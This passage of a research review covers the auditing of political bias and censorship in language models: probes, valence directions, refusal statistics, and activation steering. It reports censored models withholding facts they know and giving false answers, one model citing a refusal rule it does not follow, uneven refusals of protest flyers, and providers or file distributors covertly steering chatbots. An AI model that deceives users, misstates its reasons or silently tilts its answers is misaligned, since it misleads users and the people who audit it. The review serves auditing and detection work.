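| Marjorie Taylor Greene (simulated) | 10.6 |

Both the axis and the models' positions come from choices, so none of this is internal evidence. They also concern policies rather than treatment of people. A model's positions on health care could match Biden's, and it could still write equally good biographies of Biden and Romney.

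The positions also depend on how well Llama imitates politicians. The published Republican positions all lie between 9.5 and 10.6, while the Democratic positions are about twice as spread out. Republicans may agree more on these policies, or Llama may represent them in less detail, which would be a detail gap. The zero point in this kind of analysis is normally the average of the chosen politicians, so adding more Democrats to the 38 would make every model look more conservative. Claude's position is particularly uncertain because it sometimes refused to choose, and the analysis counted each refusal as a 50–50 split.

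Another of Phan and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring favour. They had Qwen3-14B trade off the lives and wellbeing of 64 public figures, including Biden and Trump, and calculated how much it valued each one relative to itself. The typical difference was a factor of about 35, which fell to about 15 after consistency training. These valuations are very unequal, but the summary figure doesn't show whether they favour a party, and it partly reflects how Qwen values itself compared with people. This figure, too, summarises the model's choices rather than its activations.

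### What a direct measurement would need

The closest studies of model internals decode party membership from activations. Tam's probe separates Republican from Democratic writing. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) trained a probe for each party to detect statements attributed to it, and used these probes to predict people's preferences. Kozlowski and colleagues built a good–bad axis but measured common words on it. An audit of how a model represents political figures would measure named politicians on such an axis and estimate the valence gap between the parties. The measurement takes little compute on an open-weight model, and most of the work is in making the comparison fair.

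The auditor would start by matching pairs on office, fame and period. The pairs in Phan and colleagues' list of counterparts vary in quality. Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz are a good match because both entered the Senate in 2013, but Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump are a poor one because only Trump has been president. The list also pairs Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and an accurate model should not describe them in the same tone. To match fame, the auditor could count how often each name occurs in news archives, or in the training data for a model such as OLMo 2, whose data is public.

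The valence direction should come from text without politics. As a starting point, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used short first-person passages about emotional states, subtracted the average activation for negative passages from the average for positive ones, and removed ten other directions from the result. But feeling happy is different from approving of someone, so passages that praise or criticise invented private individuals would suit this audit better, such as a plumber who does careful work or a landlord who keeps deposits. The praise and the criticism should be equally long and equally formal, or the direction will partly measure style. Before using it on politicians, the auditor should check that it ranks athletes or fictional characters sensibly.

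Removing the partisan direction from the valence direction as well, to rid it of politics, would be a mistake because it could delete the gap the auditor is looking for. If the model represents one party's politicians as better than the other's, part of the difference between the two groups will lie along both directions.

Next, the auditor would put each name into a few hundred neutral sentences, such as "[name] arrived at the meeting at ten", and average the valence scores taken at the end of each sentence. Some evidence suggests that neutral sentences work best. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) measured how positively an older kind of model rated 24 politicians. The ratings had a standard deviation of 4.35 points out of 100 in neutral sentences but only 1.29 in politically charged ones, where the rest of the sentence seems to mask the effect of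 the name.

### How a raw gap can disappear

Suppose the auditor finds that Republicans have lower valence scores than their Democratic counterparts. Two corrections are necessary before anyone calls this favour.

One correction is for the names. The auditor scores invented people with the same gender, ethnicity and age as each politician, and subtracts any difference between these invented counterparts' scores. The other correction is for scandal. The auditor can use athletes and business executives to estimate how much the valence score falls for each percentage point of a person's press coverage that is about scandal. Using people outside politics keeps political bias out of this estimate.

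All the numbers in the following example are invented. Each extra point of scandal coverage lowers valence by 0.02. Every difference is the Republican's value minus the Democrat's.

| Pair | Raw valence difference | Due to names | Extra scandal coverage (points) | Due to scandal | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governors | −0.50 | −0.10 | 20 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Senators, 1990s | −0.35 | −0.10 | 10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
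| Senators, 2020s | 0.15 | 0.00 | −5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cabinet members | −0.30 | −0.10 | 15 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| House leaders | −0.25 | 0.00 | 10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Mayors | 0.05 | 0.00 | −5 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.05 | | −0.15 | 0.00 |

On average, names and scandals account for all of the raw gap of −0.20, which on its own looks like a clear preference for Democrats. A quarter of the gap comes from the names, because three of the comparisons pair a Republican man with a Democratic woman. The rest comes from scandals, which happened to involve more of the Republicans in this sample. Six pairs are too few to exclude a remaining gap of about 0.07 in either direction. With real data, the auditor would want at least a hundred pairs, and could estimate the effects of fame and any other mismatches in a single regression.

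Correcting for the amount of scandal coverage can also hide a bias the model learned from newspapers, if they gave one party's scandals more attention than they deserved. Using convictions and official ethics findings instead of press coverage would avoid some of this problem, though prosecutors and ethics committees can be partisan too. An auditor should therefore publish the raw gap, the corrected gap and the method of correction, so that people who object to the correction can undo it.

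### Predicting treatment in new tasks

A corrected gap would still describe only the activations. To find out whether it affects the answers users get, the auditor should record the internal scores, use them to predict which politician in each pair will be treated worse, and only then run the tasks. The model might write a short biography of each politician from the same list of facts, summarise the same allegation against each, or draft a speech introducing each. Graders would see the texts with the names removed.

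If the pairs of figures with the largest internal gaps also show the largest differences in treatment, the audit has found something relevant to users. If the gaps are unrelated to treatment, the valence direction probably reflects knowledge of the figures' reputations that does not affect the model's answers, as should be the case in an even-handed model.

The internal scores also need to be compared with a simpler method, which is to run the name-swap sentiment test on the same politicians and use the results to predict favour in the biographies and speeches. That test needs no access to activations and already finds a gap between left and right. A figure-level representation audit is worth doing only if it predicts better than the name-swap test or finds unequal treatment that the test misses.

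## Models trained to stay silent on sensitive politics

Censorship makes a better test than favour towards a politician, which is a matter of degree and has no answer key to check an internal score against. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and the Chinese government still suppresses discussion of the killings. Many open-weight models from Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's R1, refuse questions about such subjects, change the topic or repeat the official account. The facts are on record, so researchers can check whether a model contains information that its answers leave out.

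### Answers without reasoning

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied three reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen 2.5 models on R1's output. Such models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. Cyberey and Evans sent them harmful requests, harmless requests and 1,455 prompts that other researchers had collected as likely targets of Chinese censorship. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, responded as follows:

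| Prompts | Contained a refusal phrase | Skipped the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Politically sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% |

Nearly all the refusals on sensitive prompts came without reasoning. In a further 33 to 44 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the answer contained neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase. These answers often matched the government's position, so an auditor who searched only for refusals would have missed them.

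To find a direction for this behaviour, Cyberey and Evans weighted each prompt's activation by how much more likely the model was to end its reasoning immediately than to begin it. In the 7B model, projections onto this direction closely tracked that difference in probability. When the researchers steered the model away from this direction, it reasoned again and gave government censorship as one reason why Tiananmen is a taboo subject.

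Steering is not clear evidence of hidden knowledge, though. On Taiwan's independence, the model upheld the One-China principle without steering, called the matter complex under moderate steering, and recognised Taiwan as an independent nation under stronger steering. That last answer takes a side in a dispute, so it can't count as a fact the model had been hiding. The skipped reasoning is also visible in the model's text, so an output test could have counted how often it happened.

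### Recognising a topic and knowing the facts

A probe can also detect a real distinction that has little to do with censorship. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Greg Frank gave four models the same 32 sensitive prompts in Chinese and had people review the answers. Qwen2.5 7B produced propaganda 94 per cent of the time. GLM-4-9B, also from a Chinese developer, answered accurately 88 per cent of the time, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was evasive 59 per cent of the time. Yet in all four models, a linear probe could tell politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy.

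An auditor who found such a direction would therefore not know whether the model censors anything or whether it contains the relevant facts. A model can represent a question about a banned movement as sensitive without encoding what happened to the movement's members.

Frank (2026) reports in *How Alignment Routes* that probes trained on shuffled labels could also reach 100 per cent accuracy. When Frank tested both sets of probes on a category of topics absent from their training data, the shuffled-label probes fell to chance, while those trained on the real labels stayed above 90 per cent.

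A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Six of the eight models that answered factually in English refused or slanted their answers when Frank asked the same questions in Chinese.

### Recovering withheld facts

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested a model's knowledge directly. They started with 960 questions on 12 topics, including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, ten for tuning and 90 for the test. They collected over 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model verify them. For a question about how people in China remember Tiananmen, the facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of Tank Man.

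The researchers asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times and counted the facts that appeared across the ten answers. They repeated this after various attempts to make the models more honest. The largest gain came in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which gave 26 per cent of the facts at first and 73 per cent after further training on examples of honesty. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so the training could not have taught the model the missing facts. The difference is a rough estimate of what the model had been withholding:

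facts withheld ≈ facts recovered − facts volunteered = 73 − 26 = 47 percentage points

Some of this could be luck, because a model that produces more text will get more details right by chance, and candles are an easy guess. Running the same procedure on invented events would measure this effect. Recovering a fact is good evidence that the model had learned it, but the 27 per cent of facts that never appeared could be ones it never learned or ones it learned but still did not output.

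Most of the successful methods did not involve reading activations. Changing the prompt format and putting unrelated truthful answers before the question both worked well. They also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B, though no method eliminated false answers. A sparse autoencoder was little help, because most of its features were tied to particular words in the text. Even without any intervention, the censored models occasionally gave a correct answer.

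### Probes compared with asking the model

Internal evidence is most useful when a model states a falsehood and auditors can't tell whether it learned the truth in training. Suppose two models both write that nobody died in the June 1989 crackdown in Beijing. One was trained only on the official account, while the other was trained on foreign newspapers and later trained not to repeat them. A probe that separates true statements from knowingly false ones should give the second model's answer a higher score for falsehood.

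Casademunt and colleagues trained such a probe on 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contained the same statement, but the user asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. They compared the probe with a text-only method, in which they showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This method worked almost as well as having the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers. The probe did about as well as the text-only method on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but worse on Qwen3 32B. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, since Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed after more of its truthful answers than its untruthful ones.

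Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results from probes in a later study, *Telling FIBS*. They trained the probes on about 150,000 conversations, most of them artificial and unrelated to Chinese politics, and tested them on six models with the same 90 questions. In every model but the smallest, the probes told deceptive answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. However, when they tested eight models trained to hide a goal, the models' tendency to admit or deny having lied did about as well as the probes, with a median AUC of 0.91, against 0.89 to 0.91 for the probes.

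The political test was also easier than a real audit would be. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that a judge had scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for deception. This left out the half-true answers, which an auditor would most need help with. Casademunt and colleagues also had more success showing a model its own answer as someone else's than asking it whether it had lied. Researchers should compare the probes with that method before concluding that probes work better than asking. Probes do need less compute, since the model doesn't have to write a long assessment of each answer.

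### Finding a topic nobody listed

All these tests began with topics that researchers already knew were sensitive. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between two models without naming a topic. They compared Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. The two models shared most of its 131,072 features, but some were reserved for each model alone. The researchers labelled one Qwen-only feature "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, and one Llama-only feature "American exceptionalism". Steering Qwen along its feature strengthened or weakened censorship, depending on the direction. Steering Llama along its feature produced claims of American superiority, but steering in the opposite direction had no interpretable effect.

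This method is probably the most promising use of internal representations here, because it can reveal topics that an output test left out, which the auditor must then check with prompts. In tests on artificial data, it found more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. Someone still has to look through thousands of features and recognise the political ones.

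### Flyers against kings and presidents

Output tests alone can expose a large political asymmetry. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). All requests were in English and came from Australia. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones.

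| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were on average 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, but this is uncertain because the sample has only ten places (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 27). Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one of the widest gaps, although it scored 94 per cent on Anthropic's paired prompts, which focus on American politics.

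The gap appeared in only some kinds of requests. The models refused equally often for both groups when asked for opinions on leaders and governments, and they refused almost all requests involving violence.

Taiwan had more refusals than the other permissive places, but the Board's table seems to have several model names in the wrong rows. It lists a 25 per cent refusal rate for Taiwan for Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing according to the text. The table matches the refusal rates in the text if the Gemini figures are swapped with the DeepSeek figures, and the GPT-5.2 figures with the GPT-5 mini figures. The 25 per cent would then belong to DeepSeek-V3.2.

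The answers also showed that the models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, saying it could not criticise any specific political leader, but it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. These outputs alone show that the model does not follow its stated rule. Activations might help to identify the real one, for instance by showing whether a refusal depends on features for illegality or for danger to the user. Llama 4 Maverick would be a good model to try this on, because it has a wide gap and its weights are public.

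### Who caused the silence

The Board says it cannot determine the cause from outputs. An auditor can't determine it from activations either, because they describe the finished model, which several training histories could have produced. A developer might have trained the model to refuse, or the model might have learned from text that a government had already shaped. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026), which reported the Board's findings, also describes a *Nature* study of the second route. ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

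A third possibility is that the silence came from another model. The models that Cyberey and Evans studied combine Alibaba's Qwen with output from DeepSeek's R1, so either company's training could be responsible. Casademunt and colleagues found that a version of R1 built on Meta's Llama stated falsehoods much less often than R1 itself, and suggested that Llama's lack of censorship may explain this.

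Refusals sometimes come from a platform's content filter rather than the model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) counts these blocks as refusals, which makes sense for measuring what users experience, but a separate filter leaves no trace in the model's activations. Running the model without the platform can distinguish filter blocks from the model's own refusals. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), earlier research traced R1's censorship to the model's own weights.

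A refusal might also reflect general caution. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* has an output-only way to check this, using political and non-political requests of similar severity:

excess political refusal = (Chinese models' political refusals − their other refusals) − (US models' political refusals − their other refusals)

If Chinese models simply refused more of everything, the excess would be zero.

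Frank's later study looked for the parts of a model that turn recognition of a sensitive topic into a refusal, but they proved hard to identify. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the attention head that seemed to start the process left all 30 test refusals in place, and intervening on 26 heads still left 18 of them. Even a complete account of how these parts produce refusals would not show who trained the model to refuse.

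Comparing versions of a model from before and after each training stage could show when it began withholding answers. Evidence of whether the developer intended this would need to come from training instructions, data records and witnesses.

### What left-right bias lacks

Censorship suits a representation audit for three reasons. Failures are easy to identify, such as denying that anyone died in an event that killed people. The facts are checkable, so researchers can label answers as true or false before examining any activations. The weights are open, so outsiders can run the probes and retrain the model. However, failures may be getting harder to identify, as the study of vision-language models finds that Chinese models are moving from refusing to reframing.

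Ordinary left-right bias usually doesn't meet the first two conditions. The typical fault is a slightly weaker op-ed or a colder tone, and no list of facts can establish how good a case against a carbon tax should have been. Models such as Llama and Qwen have open weights, but Claude, GPT and Gemini do not.

The closest equivalent to recovering withheld facts would be a test for withheld effort. An auditor could train the model further in persuasive writing, using only nonpolitical examples, and then request both op-eds again. If Bob's op-ed improved a lot and Ann's hardly changed, the model could probably have written Bob a better one from the start. Graders would still have to agree on what counts as a better op-ed.

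## Steering a model's politics by changing its activations

Auditors steer a model to find out whether the direction a probe has found affects the model's text. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes a two-part test in which adding the direction should bring out a behaviour and ablating it should suppress that behaviour. Political directions usually pass the first part, with many exceptions, and do worse on the second. The method is also risky, because somebody else could use it to push a chatbot's answers left permanently, not just for an experiment.

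A model that can write op-eds for both Ann and Bob should be steerable from one to the other, so successful steering is not evidence of bias. A difference between the effects of steering toward Ann and steering toward Bob, such as a steering gap, would be more informative.

### Over a thousand steered essays

Kim and colleagues steered three chat models with the probes they had fitted to lawmakers' voting records. At every token they changed the most predictive attention heads:

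x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is a head's activation, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations, θ is the list of probe weights, and a positive α pushes the model to the right. The researchers asked the models for statements on nine issues at seven strengths from −30 to 30, and steered between 16 and 96 heads at a time. They generated one short essay for each combination of model, issue, strength and number of heads, for a total of 1,134, and GPT-4o rated the essays for political slant.

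When 64 or more heads were steered, the correlation between the steering strength, α, and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering along the direction clearly affects the text, but α does not control the slant precisely. Squaring the correlations shows that α accounts for about 37% of the variation in slant for Llama 2, 16% for Mistral and 15% for Vicuna.

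Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. On gun control and climate change, the models wrote much longer essays when steered left than when steered right. This matters for an audit because even-handedness includes treating both sides in equal depth. But the difference may only mean that steering right moves these fairly liberal models further from their usual writing.

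The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Steering heads in Llama 2's first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in the last 11 gave −0.022. Some of those late heads predict lawmakers' ideology very well (one in layer 26 reached 0.84), so a probe can be accurate in layers where steering has almost no effect.

Steering also worked on two events that were too recent for Llama 2's training data, a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike, when the prompt supplied the facts. The model's essays supported the nuclear law in both directions, but left-steered essays cited climate and marginalised communities, while right-steered essays cited dependence on Russia and China. This suggests that the direction encodes more than memorised slogans. At steering strengths beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40 per cent of essays were coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay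 on abortion kept repeating one phrase, about not being able to work, until it ran out of space.

### Reversed stances and invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along the partisan direction learned from congressional tweets, using 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues. Tam pushed the activation at layer 18 by 15 to 30 per cent of its length. The direction is stable by that layer, and enough layers remain to act on the change.

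Steering reversed some of the model's stances. Its completion of "Medicare for All would" described more equitable care for every American when it was steered left and a nightmare for taxpayers when it was steered right. In other cases, steering changed the tone but left the facts much the same. For example, one version described Bernie Sanders as a champion of the working class, and the other described him as part of the radical left.

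Steering shifted the output in the intended direction less reliably than these examples suggest. Three of the ten steered completions in Tam's main table of examples went the wrong way. On packing the Supreme Court, a cause of the left, pushing the model left produced a warning against the idea, and pushing it right produced a defence of its legality. On Obamacare, pushing the model right still produced an argument against repeal. The paper calls the effects "systematic and predictable", but Tam acknowledges in the follow-up that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect.

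The model also invented quotations from real people. When pushed rightward at the gentlest setting, it wrote that the Republican congressman Mo Brooks had called Medicare for All a massive tax increase, "likely in the range of 20–30%". When pushed leftward on the Supreme Court, it wrote that Barack Obama had called expansion a "grave threat" at an online fundraiser. Tam could not trace these statements to anything the speakers had said. Under leftward pushes, the model also invented remarks by Anthony Fauci and other public health figures. The speakers usually fit the political direction of the push, which makes the quotations more believable than random errors.

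It is unclear how much of the invention comes from pushing the model towards a party. Ablation, which pushes towards neither party, also produced a false newspaper byline with a date and time. Many completions read like clippings from web pages, which a model may write without any steering when given a bare sentence to finish. Counting invented sources in unsteered answers to the same 150 prompts would settle this.

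Steering can also change answers to questions that aren't about politics. When asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other cheap cities when pushed right. Its advice on home energy barely changed. When asked about cars, the model put a Tesla and a Prius at the top of its list when pushed right, so the steering direction doesn't match every popular stereotype.

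The pushes in these experiments can be much larger than ordinary partisan differences. In the follow-up, Tam reports an average partisan score of −0.086 for Democrats' tweets and 0.080 for Republicans', a gap of 0.166. The strongest push along the whole direction changed the score by 12, which is 72 times that gap. A push that large can show what the direction is able to do to the text, but it gives little evidence about the effect of a difference of ordinary size.

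### What ablation leaves behind

Ablating this direction did not always leave neutral text, which suggests that partisan slant does not come from this direction alone. The model described Sanders simply as a senator from Vermont. But it completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a step back for patients and doctors, and it wrote that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis.

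Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean, which the paper describes as mostly to the left. The lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, because the people who rated its answers leaned left or because progressive framing is common in its training data. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, and ablation removes only one of them. Or later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from information stored elsewhere.

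A leftward lean in the weights can't explain the Medicare completion, which leans right. Another of Tam's results gives some support to the idea of several dimensions. The line from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one separates the parties much less well than the probe does (an AUC of 0.715 against 0.945), so the probe's direction is not the one along which the parties' averages differ most.

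Suppose activations have two dimensions. In the first, the parties' averages differ by 1, and texts from the same party have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the second, the averages differ by 3, but the standard deviation is 6. A good probe relies almost entirely on the first dimension because it is much less noisy. Ablating the probe's direction removes the difference of 1 but leaves the difference of 3, which later layers can still use.

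An auditor can test whether the ablation was incomplete by training a new probe on the ablated activations and checking whether it still separates the parties. If the auditor samples only one completion per prompt, some of the remaining lean may also be due to chance.

### Other tasks, pictures and languages

A direction that changes a model's essays might not change its other outputs. Zhang (2025) steered three models with probes for lawmakers' ideology and tested them on other political tasks. In the first task, the models judged whether each of 240 one-sentence policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. The table gives the correlation between α and the average label. A negative correlation means that a model called more statements conservative when steered left.

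| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Llama 2 and, mostly, Qwen behaved as if their own position had moved, so that everything else looked further to the other side. Llama 3.1 tended to do the opposite. Zhang suggests that the model treats having a slant and detecting one as the same thing, but this doesn't explain why the correlation changes sign at 32 heads. Each correlation comes from only seven averages, so any value between about −0.75 and 0.75 could be chance. Larger correlations show that the trend is consistent, but they don't show that the effect is large.

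In the second task, the model answered "as a liberal" or "as a conservative" whether it would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often, while Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction and Qwen hardly moved. Zhang concludes that voting may depend on other representations, and that alignment training may counteract the steering. A simpler explanation for the liberal persona's result is that liberals do mostly vote for Biden over Trump, so the model may just have kept giving the correct answer.

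The third task was to rewrite slanted statements neutrally, and Llama 2 failed it whether it was steered left or right. When steered left, it added "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender rights, and when steered right, it stressed individual actions and then became incoherent. This is worrying because people who ask for a neutral version are unlikely to check it for slant.

In a later thesis, Zhang applied a direction learned from text to Janus-Pro, a model that generates images as well as text. For the prompt "A politician", steering left produced softer facial expressions and steering right produced stiffer postures. At a strength of 100, steering left showed Hillary Clinton in a high-collared Zhongshan suit among comrades, and steering right showed her in a black leather jacket. These few images, made at an extreme setting, show only that a direction learned from text can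 affect images.

Gurgurov and colleagues found that steering directions built from English text also work in other languages. They built directions for Llama 3.1 8B from 2,560 English texts, half liberal and half conservative, and gave the steered model the Political Compass Test. The directions moved its answers the intended way in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But their main setting shifted a quarter of all attention heads by 25 standard deviations each, which made many answers unusable in some languages. When they steered left at that strength, about 33 of the 62 Turkish answers were unusable, compared with one or two in English, so the Turkish coordinates are based on less than half of the test.

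### Steering as a remedy for bias

Developers initially hoped to correct a model by turning a few features up or down. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company has since replaced. The model kept most of its general knowledge at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but its test scores fell sharply outside that range.

Within the safe range, the features had side effects that could not be predicted from their labels. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for concern about immigration increased them by only 3.9. A political neutrality feature increased them by 24 points. It may have been moving these answers towards an even split rather than making the model more conservative, since it also moved anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50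 per cent, the neutral figure on that test. Features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced social biases, such as age and disability bias. In preliminary tests, however, Anthropic found that ordinary prompts had comparable effects and side effects.

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried to remove political bias from DeepSeek and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters. They combined directions from five layers and reported reductions of 50 to 60 per cent on social questions. On economic questions the combination achieved less than 5 per cent, and a direction from a single layer achieved up to about 30. These figures depend on counting words from two short lists, one for each side:

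bias = (words from list A − words from list B) / (all listed words)

reduction = |bias before| − |bias after|

The progressive word list includes "equality" and "rights", and the conservative one includes "traditional" and "family values". A sentence about gun rights therefore counts as progressive, and a tirade that uses none of the listed words counts as perfectly balanced. If steering moves an answer from 0.5 to −0.5, the measured reduction in bias is zero, even though the answer has changed sides. Nadeem and colleagues recognise that word lists miss subtle bias. They also scored the models' stances in Urdu, and these mostly moved towards the middle. That is somewhat better evidence, but neither measure tests whether Ann and Bob get equally good help.

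Even with a perfect measure of political lean, a constant push can't make every answer neutral if the model's lean varies by topic. Suppose readers rate a model's answers at −4 on taxes, −1 on abortion and 2 on policing, where negative numbers are left-leaning and zero is neutral. The average is −1. A push that moves every answer right by 1 brings the average to zero, but it also moves the policing answer further from neutral, from 2 to 3.

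A newer method, *IDEEA* (2026), chooses a direction for each input and was more effective than fixed directions in several tests, including one on political polarity. This could help with the constant-push problem, but it would also make the correction harder to inspect, because the operator would no longer apply the same change to every answer.

### A provider that tilts its own chatbot

A company that runs a chatbot has the access it needs to steer the model. Kim and colleagues warn that providers could use their method to deliver biased answers without public debate. The change would not appear in the system prompt or the stored weights, so an auditor who examined only those would miss it. The company could also steer the model only for some users, or only in the month before an election.

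Still, a company that wanted slanted answers would probably do better with a system prompt or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes that steering often works less well than prompting. It found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. The paper's method learns how strongly to steer at each token, which brings the results closer to those of prompting. A company might still prefer steering because it is easier to hide, since users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its prompt.

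To detect a covert tilt, an auditor could send the same questions to the public chatbot and to a reference copy with the declared prompt. The questions should include some that seem harmless, such as where to move. A consistent political difference between the answers would reveal an undeclared change, but not how it was made. With access to the live system's activations, the auditor could also run the same text through both copies and subtract one set of activations from the other. Constant steering would produce the same difference αv at the steered layer for every text, even a recipe. Disclosure rules would need to cover changes made while the model runs, as well as its prompt and weights.

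### Altered copies of open models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can steer it, and the 2,560 labelled texts that Gurgurov and colleagues used are not hard to collect. A fixed steering vector can also be saved in the model's file, as a constant added at the chosen layer, so that everyone who installs that copy gets the political slant without knowing.

Steering takes less computing than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is probably more dangerous because it can teach a model to write fluent propaganda, whereas strong steering tends to leave traces such as repetition and useless answers. In either case, a user who has the model file can compare it with the developer's original and see that someone has changed it. A user who reaches the model only through a website has to compare its answers with those of an unmodified copy.

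### Corrections that do harm

Steering meant to correct a model's political bias may cause more trouble than steering meant to spread propaganda. If a company finds that its chatbot leans left and steers it to the right, Tam's results suggest that the chatbot might then make up statements by a congressman. Zhang warns that an intervention meant to reduce bias in one task may introduce it in another. Such side effects are common enough that *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses the term "entanglement" for cases where a change aimed at one safety behaviour affects others.

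The developer has full access and could try a prompt first. One prompt can include instructions to be balanced and not to invent sources, and the model can apply them differently to different requests. Fine-tuning can also reward several qualities at once, as Phan and colleagues did with balance and helpfulness. A constant change to the activations offers no comparable way to protect accuracy.

Such harm should be the easiest to detect, because the company wants to find it. To do so, the company has to test more than the score it set out to improve, by checking quotations against their sources, repeating paired prompts, and testing nonpolitical questions and other languages.

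### A setting prescribed by a regulator

A regulator might order a company to keep a partisan score near zero or to turn up a neutrality feature. The regulator would normally rely on the company to apply the setting and report the result. It could not tell whether the company had complied unless it inspected the running model.

The same setting would not have the same effect in two different models. Steering left had opposite effects on bias detection in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. An α of 25 is also a different size of push in different studies, because Gurgurov and colleagues scaled their directions to length one and Kim and colleagues did not. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that success can change substantially when researchers change only the activations they use to build the direction. A regulator would have to specify α, the scaling and the activations used, and revise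 them for each new model.

A target of zero could also create a political lean. The Llama model that gave balanced answers had an average score of 0.169. Reducing that to zero would take a leftward push slightly larger than the gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweets. If the model resisted the push, as Tam found with single features, the company would meet the target and users would get the same answers as before. If it didn't, the regulator's target would make a balanced chatbot less balanced.

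A government that could prescribe a steering vector could tilt every chatbot in the country at once. A compulsory system prompt would be a bad idea too, but citizens could at least read it and object, whereas few people could interpret a vector of 4,096 numbers. Any government that prescribed a vector should publish it, along with the model's answers with and without the vector, so that outsiders could look for a slant.

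### Is steering reversible and measurable?

An operator who kept the original weights can undo steering by setting α to zero. Defenders of steering can cite this as an advantage, along with the fact that its size is known exactly. But deleting a system prompt is just as easy, and a developer can undo fine-tuning by going back to an earlier copy. Someone who receives only a file with an ablation built into its weights can't recover what the ablation removed.

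Steering can be turned off, but the text it produced is harder to take back. A user may already have published an invented quotation. Within a conversation, earlier answers remain in the model's input, so a slanted answer can influence later ones after steering stops. An auditor could measure this influence by steering only the first answer and rating the next five for slant.

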